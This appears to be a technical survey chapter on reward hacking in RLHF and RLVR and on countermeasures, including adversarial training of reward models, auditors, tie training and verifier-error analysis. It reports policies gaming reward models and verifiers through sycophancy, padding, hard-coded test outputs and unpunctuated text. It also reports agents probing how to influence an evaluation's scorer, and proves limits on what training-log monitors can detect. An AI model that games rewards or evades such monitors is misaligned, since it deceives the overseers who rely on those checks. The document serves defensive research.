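Chi-squared weights at a fixed low temperature gave little protection on the arm tasks. The two kinds of weights had similar true returns at equal distance from the original proposals, and Bakshi and Bose conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly by staying closer to those proposals. The calibrated rule did much better. The rule also averages five reward models, but hard search with the same average reached only 611 on the drawer with synthetic labels and 351 on the plate. On every task except hopper, the rule still did worse than running the cloned policy directly, and it was too cautious on a window-opening task where search helps.

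Accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of failure. The reward model trained on human labels predicted 97% of held-out choices, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard search. The model trained on 500 synthetic labels reached 88%, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. Disagreement among the five reward models understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

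A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the calibration pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded in every run. Correcting the first person's results for the many pairs they had called ties also raised the success rate to 10 of 10.

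These results come from small reward models in simulated tasks, and most are based on 10 runs. The largest improvement on the drawer task came from using half of the 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own trajectories, which raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Adding a penalty on ensemble disagreement raised it further to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

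## Removing misleading features from the reward

The countermeasures so far do little about the assistant's confident tone, because the ensemble members share the error and the reference policy already uses the tone. Raising the share of overconfident answers from 29.9%, as in the earlier example, to 100% gives a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 2.3. To fix the tone, the team has to change the reward itself.

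### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

Preference comparisons record which response won but not why. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user are also easier to detect than correctness. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they remain when training compresses many human criteria into one score.

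The causal structure for length looks like this:

length ← informativeness → quality

Informed writers include more facts, which makes their answers both longer and better. Length itself doesn't cause quality, so adding words without adding facts doesn't improve an answer.

Suppose each fact takes 20 words and adds 1 point of quality. The number of facts has a standard deviation of 2, and padding varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 words. The variance of length is 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, and its covariance with quality is 80. The best prediction of quality from length alone therefore adds 80/2,000 = 0.04 points per word. A reward model that relied on this prediction would give 20 words of padding 0.8 points, the same as 20 words containing a new fact.

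Raters may also like length for its own sake, which would add an arrow from length to the rater's choice. Liu and colleagues prove that we can't always determine from comparisons whether this arrow exists. If length and quality are perfectly correlated, for instance, either one explains the choices equally well.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Take pairs in which the reward model can't tell which answer is correct, and suppose the more confident answer wins 80% of them. If the reward model adds *w* points for confidence, the average preference loss is

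−0.8 log σ(w) − 0.2 log σ(−w)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest when σ(w) = 0.8, which gives w = ln 4, or 1.39. A million pairs with the same proportions have the same minimum.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case for small score differences. A misleading feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with features that matter. With enough data, these two effects cancel if the reward model can measure everything the choices depend on and the choices follow the logistic formula. Reward models that can't check facts don't meet the first condition.

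An accompanying forum post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, describes a test with a small neural network and synthetic preferences. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the misleading features and quality, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training combines three goals:

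1. The sum of the two outputs should predict which response won.
2. The length output should correlate with the number of tokens, and the quality output should not.
3. The two outputs should use perpendicular directions in the network's internal representation.

Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 22,065 human comparisons. Accuracy is in percent.

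| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy when the longer response won | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy when the shorter response won | 39.3 | 45.4 |

Both models did worse than chance when the shorter response won, but ODIN was closer.

The ODIN paper compares policies by plotting GPT-4's ratings against average response length, so that a policy can't look better just by writing more. At 210 tokens and above, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the baselines at the same length, even though the baselines had a larger tuning budget. Eight students who compared models with similar response lengths also preferred ODIN's. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward helped less than ODIN did. A larger KL penalty limited length but also kept the policy near its starting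 point and lowered its ratings.

However, zero correlation with length is a questionable goal because informative answers are longer. In the example with facts and padding, subtracting 0.04 points per word from the true quality makes the reward uncorrelated with length. This discourages padding, since adding 20 words of it lowers the reward by 0.8 points, but it also undervalues facts, since a new fact raises the reward by 0.2 points instead of 1.

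The direction of length bias also varies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) finds that ordinary reward models preferred shorter answers in mathematics, so a length penalty would have made the bias worse there.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues change the training data instead, so they don't have to name the feature. They shuffle the dataset and pair each prompt with responses to other prompts as well as its own. Three rules supply the labels:

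- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original winner wins.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie.

Suppose 80% of winners and 20% of losers sound confident. In the added pairs, each side draws equally on winners and losers, so half of the responses on each side sound confident and tone no longer predicts the label.

The added pairs raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train policies with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, so longer answers probably don't explain the gain. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the method works.

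The paper claims that the added pairs entirely remove the influence of misleading features. That seems too strong, because the original pairs remain in the data and still favour a confident tone. Off-topic answers are also easy to reject, and once the reward model reliably rejects them, the pairs that contain them have almost no effect on its other weights. The ties probably do more to reduce the weight on tone.

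The method also assumes that the misleading feature doesn't depend on the prompt. But agreement with the user does depend on it, since a response can agree only with an opinion that the prompt contains. In the added pairs, a response that agrees with the user is preferred to an off-topic one that can't agree or disagree, so shuffling could even strengthen the bias toward agreement.

### Training on ties

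Moya and colleagues use ties between answers of equal quality to the same prompt. For the factual assistant, the team could take a correct answer and change only its tone:

- "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
- "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869, though I'm not certain."

If the team considers them equally good, it labels each one the winner half the time and trains with the usual preference loss.

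At w = 1.39, the reward model gives the confident answer an 80% chance of winning. When the label agrees, training raises *w* in proportion to the remaining 20%. When the label disagrees, training lowers *w* in proportion to the full 80%. Averaged over both labels, the push is

½(0.2) − ½(0.8) = −0.3

In general, it equals −½ tanh(w/2), which is only −0.05 at w = 0.2 and zero at w = 0. Both answers give the same date, so the pair doesn't directly affect the weight for correctness.

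The final weight depends on how many ties the team adds to the original pairs:

| Ties per 100 original pairs | Confident answer wins | Weight on tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 300 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 900 | 53% | 0.12 |

The team could instead add pairs in which a hesitant correct answer beats a confident wrong one. In this calculation, 60 such pairs would bring the weight to zero, and more would make the reward model score hesitant answers higher. Ties can't push the weight past zero. As the forum post argues, they also reduce the weight on unnamed features if the tied answers happen to differ in them.

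Moya and colleagues tested ties by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels. Features such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant features, such as lobby size and building age, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The table shows accuracy (%) when that correlation continued, disappeared or reversed.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
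|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant features | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The researchers knew which features were irrelevant and used that knowledge to build the ties. They also measured choices between fixed options, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy searches for high-scoring responses.

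Some ties help more than others, so a team can save training time by choosing among them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives how each tie affects a simplified model's reliance on misleading features, and shows that some ties increase it. The exact calculation requires knowing the features, so the paper also proposes choosing ties whose two responses receive the most different scores from the current model. Both methods reduced reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

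A tie is only as reliable as the judgment that the two answers are equal. If a rater misses the error in a confident answer and rates it equal to a correct one, training on that tie weakens the reward for correctness. According to the forum post, ties can't correct errors that even the most careful available judge would miss. They can still reduce the reward's weight on features that impress a hurried judge without making the answer better.

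### Compressing what the reward model knows

*InfoRM* (2024) tries to remove irrelevant features without naming them or changing the data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend the method. They place a bottleneck inside the reward model, which turns each response into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and a second network computes the reward from this list. Training maximizes

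information about the preference − b × other information about the response

where *b* sets the strength of the compression. The reward model therefore tends to discard details that don't help it predict choices.

Compression is a weak defence against misleading features, because those features help predict choices. When confident answers win 80% of the time and the reward model can't check the facts, tone provides 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to predict each choice. Tone also takes little space to represent, so the bottleneck tends to keep it. Compression should work better against details that matched the training labels by chance.

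Miao and colleagues also use the compressed representation to detect hacking. They measure how far each response's list of numbers, *s*, lies from the average for the reference policy, *m*, using the Mahalanobis distance:

√((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference policy's responses. If the list has only one number, this is the distance in standard deviations. If the numbers are normally distributed, a statistical test can flag responses at distances that fewer than 1% of reference responses would reach. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, and a rise in it during training is a warning of hacking. A related penalty reduces each response's reward by a multiple of its distance.

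Miao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| InfoRM policy against | Helpful: won, lost | Harmless: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 71.1, 13.4 | 69.7, 5.9 |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 62.1, 14.7 | 29.7, 37.8 |
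| Ensemble mean | 34.8, 22.0 | 49.6, 19.9 |

The KL-penalized policy beat InfoRM on harmlessness. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% of those comparisons and lost 27.1%.

Across four language models, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much further from the reference average than normal ones. GPT-4 also made the quality judgments, so any hacking it missed would be absent from both the labels and the judgments. Like other distributional constraints, the distance penalty also misses confident wrong answers that the reference policy often gives.

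### Finding the feature and what replaces it

Methods that target specific features need someone to list those features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons linked to five named biases. With seven possible neuron counts for each bias, there are 16,807 combinations to search. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and hacked responses to remove several directions at once from the reward model's final layer, so it still needs examples of the hacking it is meant to remove. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of hacking, and the paper concludes that a combination of internal directions explains hacking better than isolated surface cues do.

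A team can test a more general method by adding a misleading feature to the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adds a flattering opening to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the opening appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so a reward model that relies on it loses accuracy.

Successfully removing one misleading feature from the reward can still push the policy towards another. Suppose the reward gives weights of 1 to quality, 1 to tone and 0.5 to formatting. All three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy has a KL cap of 2 nats. The policy with the highest expected reward raises quality and tone by 1.33 standard deviations each and formatting by 0.67. If tone is removed, quality rises by 1.79 and formatting by 0.89, each about a third more than before.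 With a fixed KL penalty instead of a cap, removing tone would not change how far the policy raises formatting.

Retraining can make the problem worse by giving more weight to other features that correlate with the missing one, so the advice in *Reward Bias Substitution* to track several features also applies here.

Tone can also be part of an answer's quality, because a well-judged "I'm not certain" helps the reader decide whether to check the answer. Ties would remove the reward for unearned confidence, but they would not teach the assistant when to sound sure. To teach that, the team needs pairs in which a confident correct answer beats a hesitant correct one, and pairs in which a hesitant wrong answer beats a confident wrong one. No single weight on tone can fit both kinds of pair, so the reward model has to score tone together with correctness, and the labels have to come from people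 who have checked the facts.

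## Adversarial training against exploitation

Ordinary ratings rarely reveal an exploit like the stock phrase. In the earlier example, "Hope that settles it" ends one reference answer in a thousand, so 1,000 new comparisons would include about two answers that end with it. Adversarial training searches for such answers and teaches the reward model to reject them.

### The loop

1. Train a separate policy, the attacker, to find responses that the reward model scores high but that are probably bad.
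2. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the attacker's response as rejected.
3. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and the new pairs.
4. Attack the new reward model, and repeat until the attacks stop working.

The new pairs have a large effect because, as with ties, the preference loss has the largest gradient where the reward model is wrong. If the reward model scores an exploit 3 points above the ordinary response, the adversarial pair starts with about 20 times the influence of an ordinary pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points.

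Adding random noise to the training responses wouldn't have this effect. Four words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would form the stock phrase about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ tries. An attacker that starts from the reference policy already produces it once in a thousand answers, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common.

### How Adv-RM finds and labels exploits

The second step needs some way to tell that a response is bad without asking a person. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces Adv-RM, which uses a second reward model for this. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the second one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's reward is

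r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ is above a threshold, and r₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the average r₁ of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough to make the reward lower in the second case than in the first. With the tested λ values of 8 to 12, the attacker gains most by lowering the second score while keeping the first above the threshold. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce good responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees.

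Suppose the factual assistant's second reward model learned from ratings that didn't include the stock phrase. With λ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0, four answers might earn the attacker these rewards:

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the stock phrase | 2 | −2 | 22 |
| Correct and clear | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Wrong but confident | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Gibberish | −2 | −2 | −27 |

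After training the attacker, the researchers keep only the responses for which r₁ is above the threshold and r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the initial policy. If r₁ − λr₂ is normally distributed, only 2.5% of the initial policy's responses would pass the second test. Because λ is large, passing this test depends mostly on r₂. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7 on the initial policy's responses, a response with r₁ = 1 passes only if r₂ is below about −1.7.

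Each surviving response becomes the rejected response in a pair. The preferred response comes from the initial policy and has an above-average r₁, which makes it less likely to be poor. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

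The labels are guesses, but an experiment with a gold reward model supports them. The correlation between the gold score and the disagreement of two reward models was only −0.05 on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Large disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad response, but small differences in disagreement are a poor guide to quality. This is also a reason not to penalize disagreement throughout training.

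### What the attacks found

The researchers first attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on a gold model's labels. Under their strict test, an attack succeeds if the attacked model scores the response above average and the gold model scores it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. A method that replaces words with synonyms never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 1.3% of prompts when run for three times the number of steps that produced the best policy.

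Weighting the two reward models equally reduced the attacker's success rate from 93% to 16% on its training prompts, and removing the score threshold reduced it to zero.

They then attacked three large public reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the attacked model preferred the attacker's response and the judge preferred the other one.

| Attacked model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges |
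|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, so the human percentages are approximate. The 24% may be too low because the exploits can also fool a language model judge.

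### Stability and final quality

In the gold-reward experiments, policies trained with Adv-RM's reward model ended with a gold reward at least as high as those trained with any other method tested. The other methods included using an ensemble's mean, using the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the earlier method of borrowing responses from other prompts. Peak gold reward improved only slightly. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline, so a team that already stops training at the right checkpoint would gain less.

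With human preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. Borrowed responses were a strong baseline, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. A team can use both. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised total compute from 224 to 672 GPU hours, because each round trains an attacker and another reward model.

### Auditing responses during training

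Retraining isn't the only way to use an attacker's responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an attacker against a fixed reward model, together with a classifier called the auditor. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuinely good. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy then receives

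proxy reward × A^γ

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Among responses with high proxy rewards, the auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At γ = 2, responses with these probabilities would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula needs positive rewards, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

The researchers tested three kinds of hacking. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming is the rate at which it cheats on a programming task's tests instead of solving the task. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

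| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Response length (tokens) | Test gaming (%) | Code solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
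| Retraining on the auditor's attack data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the new attacker's responses reduced hacking more than Adv-RM did, which suggests that the attacker found more relevant exploits. The auditor reduced hacking further. The researchers explain this by contrasting a one-time repair, which a policy can eventually get around, with an auditor that checks every response. But they freeze the auditor before the final training run, so it doesn't learn about new exploits either.

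Better information may explain part of the advantage, because the researchers checked the auditor's examples of good responses against measures of success for each task, and Adv-RM has no such check. The auditing method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and the researchers warn that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

### Errors the attacker cannot recognize

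In the earlier table of four answers, the attacker gets the same reward for the confident wrong answer as for the correct one, because both reward models overrate the wrong answer. Adv-RM therefore trains the attacker to avoid errors the two models share, and the filter discards any that remain. Replacing the second reward model with one trained on fact-checked ratings would let the attacker find confident wrong answers.

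Adv-RM can also make the opposite mistake, labeling an unusual but correct answer as rejected because the second model underrates it. Human judges didn't confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, though that fifth may include ties, since judges could call two responses equally good. A team can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of the new pairs before retraining.

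Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, label each response as good or bad according to the policy that generated it. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, they start with a policy trained to give good responses. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next tokens that lowers the reward, with a bonus for likelihood to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, they train a policy on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward. This method can correct scores that are too low, whereas Adv-RM looks only for scores that are too high.

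Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs they expected to be most influential, adding about 10% more pairs. On average, the new reward model lost less accuracy than an ordinary one when they made responses wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put them in capitals, though capitals alone caused a slight decline. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs for each dataset, these differences could be due to chance. The labels depend on each policy staying good or bad while the search changes its words, and they don't claim that the result is robust to every change.

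The policy itself could also supply the labels. Wang and colleagues discuss URPO, a method in which one model both writes answers and judges them. Its results suggest that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

### Unseen exploits and stronger optimizers

When the attacks stop succeeding, the reward model may be robust only to that attacker. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, test this by training reward models against some attacks and evaluating them on others. Three attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one:

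- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps** use the reward model's weights to choose replacement tokens.
- **Plausible swaps** use a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context.

The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The table gives success rates in percent. The combined training also includes small worst-case changes to the token embeddings.

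| Reward model trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Robustness to one kind of edit partly carried over to others, but training on edits gave little protection against inserted sentences. In a related test on models that rank search results, training against simple edits slightly increased the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

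None of the reward models were trained on plausible swaps, so that column shows how they handle an unseen attack. Combined training raised the average number of edit steps from 49 to 83, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The search could try about 131,000 candidates per response, far more than most training runs sample for one prompt. Tamber and colleagues also found that smaller searches can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

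The results were more encouraging in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues compared policies trained with the combined reward model and the ordinary one, using Llama-3.1-8B and two KL penalty strengths. A language model judge preferred the combined model's policy in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 40% to 43%. The combined model's policies also had lower KL divergence. A more strongly trained version of the combined model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary reward model but still produced better policies. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons therefore isn't enough to judge whether adversarial training has worked.

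In the auditing experiments, how well an auditor works on exploits it wasn't trained on also depends on how similar they are to the ones it was trained on. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, almost as much as one trained on length. But it reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Training an attacker only to game code tests also raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, so a team should keep the attacker separate from any model it plans to release.

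There is little evidence about how well adversarial training holds up against stronger optimizers. In both the Adv-RM and auditing experiments, the attacker and the final policy started from the same model or the same kind of model. A larger policy could find exploits that the attacker missed. Before relying on the repaired reward model, a team can attack it again with a stronger model, a larger search budget and a method not used in training.

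Another option is to keep updating the evaluator while the policy trains. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's music from music in a dataset, and rewards the policy for output that resembles the dataset. If this network improves too quickly, the policy gets little useful feedback, so at first the researchers update the network only once for every five policy updates. Resemblance to the dataset is a limited measure of quality. For the factual assistant, such a network might detect the repeated stock phrase but accept a wrong answer written in a normal style.

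### Effects on noise and extrapolation

Adversarial training does little to reduce ordinary estimation noise, because the raters' mistakes remain in the original data and the new pairs cover unusual responses. Adv-RM raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 83.3% to 84.0%. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, combined training changed average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. But Adv-RM can correct large errors that arise by chance in one training run. In its gold-reward experiments, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so the attacker searched for such errors.

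The effect on extrapolation error can be larger. If the assistant's second reward model doesn't share the length bonus, the attacker will probably find padded 900-word answers, and the new pairs will then provide the first labels for answers of that length.

But every long answer in those pairs loses, so the reward model might learn to reject all long answers, including those that need the detail. Collecting ratings on the current policy's responses, as Gao and colleagues suggest, provides good and bad examples from the region the policy is entering. The attacker's examples may come from regions the policy would never reach. For extrapolation error, a team should therefore add rated examples of good long answers to the adversarial pairs.

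### Policies that model their evaluator

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their overoptimization curves might break down once models became capable of it. That assessment was out of date by 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents took a sustained interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked and how to influence its verdict.

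The scorer in that case was part of an evaluation, so the finding doesn't show how often policies manipulate reward models during training. But a policy with the same ability to predict how the evaluator works might write a rare exploit on its first attempt, so an exploit's rarity would offer less protection.

A capable policy could also learn to satisfy both the reward model and the detector. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on hacking that is harder to see. Each round of adversarial training therefore needs an attacker about as capable as the policy, and people should audit some of the responses that pass every automatic check.

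## Wrong answers that the checker accepts

In RLVR, a verifier assigns the reward, usually 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. But a test suite may omit the inputs on which a program fails, and an answer checker may pass a correct final number that rests on invalid reasoning. We use "accepted error" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The harm these errors do depends partly on whether they are random.

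### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, deciding afresh each time. A correct answer then earns 0.9 points on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 point to 0.7. In general, this advantage is

1 − (share of correct answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as it is positive, the policy with the highest average reward is still the one that answers correctly most often. Learning takes more samples because each verdict carries less information. A team that knows both error rates can restore the original averages by subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing by 0.7.

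A verifier's systematic mistakes don't average out. Suppose one verifier accepts each of 100 wrong answers 1% of the time, while another always accepts one of them and never accepts the other 99. Both have a 1% error rate across these answers, but only the second reliably accepts a wrong answer that the policy can exploit.

Most of the 2026 studies that *Wrong the Same Way* reviews fit this distinction. Plesner and colleagues found that training with verifier noise of up to 20% kept validation reward within one point of the reward reached with a clean verifier. Rad and colleagues found that noise changed how long training took but not where it ended, provided Youden's index stayed positive. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or made it collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. Helff and colleagues asked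 models to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RLVR, the models often just listed each example's label, which was all the verifier checked.

However, systematic errors don't always spread. Zhang compared leaky test suites with hardened ones and found that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the base model already wrote. By contrast, Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified hacking when about 1% of the fine-tuning demonstrations had shown it.

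### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

When a checker accepts more answers, the share of answers that are both accepted and correct can rise or fall. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 30%. Accepted correct answers then rise from 48% to 56% of all answers. They would fall to 40% if the wrong share rose to 50% instead.

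*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives when the wrong share grows. In its simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate score for each. The log of the ratio of errors to correct answers then changes at a rate of

(1 − acceptance) × (probability of the error − probability of the correct answer)

Plain gradient training makes the more common accepted answer gain on the other. If the policy answers correctly 30% of the time and gives the accepted error 10% of the time, the rate is −0.12, so the error becomes less common relative to the correct answer. The KL optimum instead keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers fixed.

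A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so making one answer more likely affects the others. Let s_G be the average direction in weight space that makes correct answers more likely, and let s_H and s_N be the directions for accepted errors and rejected answers. If *q* is the wrong share of accepted answers, it grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones favours accepted errors even more than correct answers. For example, learning to match a test's expected output might favour programs that hard-code the output more than programs that compute it. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. An increase in errors can therefore lead to a further increase.

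In one of the paper's simulations, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4*q*, so errors should initially gain ground if *q* is above 25%. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The analysis assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

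### What the training record cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a team can't be sure of detecting wrong answers that the checker accepts from its training logs alone, however detailed the logs are.

Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B to the same problem. In one case A is correct and B is wrong, and in the other case B is correct and A is wrong. Now imagine running the same training procedure in both cases, with the same random choices:

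1. Both runs start from the same policy, so they sample the same response.
2. The verifier gives that response the same reward, because its verdict doesn't depend on which answer is really correct.
3. Both policies receive the same update, so the next step also starts identically.

The records match at every step, including the probabilities, the gradients and anything computed from them, so a monitor that uses only the record must give the same result in both cases. By the same argument, it can't distinguish a run with accepted errors from one where every accepted answer is correct. This resembles the earlier result that an ensemble's scores can't reveal a shared error.

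The proof also covers methods that adjust training. A controller that uses only the record makes the same adjustment in both cases. To reduce errors without losing correct answers, it would have to lower B but not A when A is correct, and lower A but not B when B is correct, which no single update can do.

A KL penalty is one such controller, since it uses only the policy, the reference policy and the verifier's rewards. It does limit how much the error rate can change. If training starts at the reference policy with acceptance p₀ and follows the exact gradient, the penalty can't exceed the gain in reward, so

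KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of accepted errors can then change by at most √(KL/2). With p₀ = 50% and β = 10, the limit is 16 percentage points. At β = 0.1, it is above 100 points, so it offers no protection. Even a tight limit doesn't determine whether errors rise or fall.

The researchers used a simulation with two opposite labellings of the accepted answers to test gradient regularization, which beat the KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Without regularization, every recorded update both reduced errors and preserved correct answers under the first labelling, and none did under the second. At the strongest setting, none did under the first labelling and fewer than a quarter did under the second. Tuning the strength changed which labelling benefited, but the team could not know which labelling was true.

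The proof shows that no monitor can be guaranteed to work for every possible labelling, but one may still work on a particular task. A reviewer who knows that a program shouldn't contain the tests' expected outputs can catch many cheats by reading the code. That knowledge comes from the task rather than the verifier's rewards.

### Using audits to correct the update

An audit provides the missing information by checking whether an accepted answer is really correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to change each training update:

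1. Audit each accepted response with a known probability.
2. Use the wrong ones to estimate the direction in weight space that makes accepted errors more common.
3. Remove the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
4. Subtract the remainder from the ordinary update.

Without the third step, the correction might suppress correct answers that depend on the same weights. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so if a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any fall in accepted wrong answers means an equal rise in accepted correct ones.

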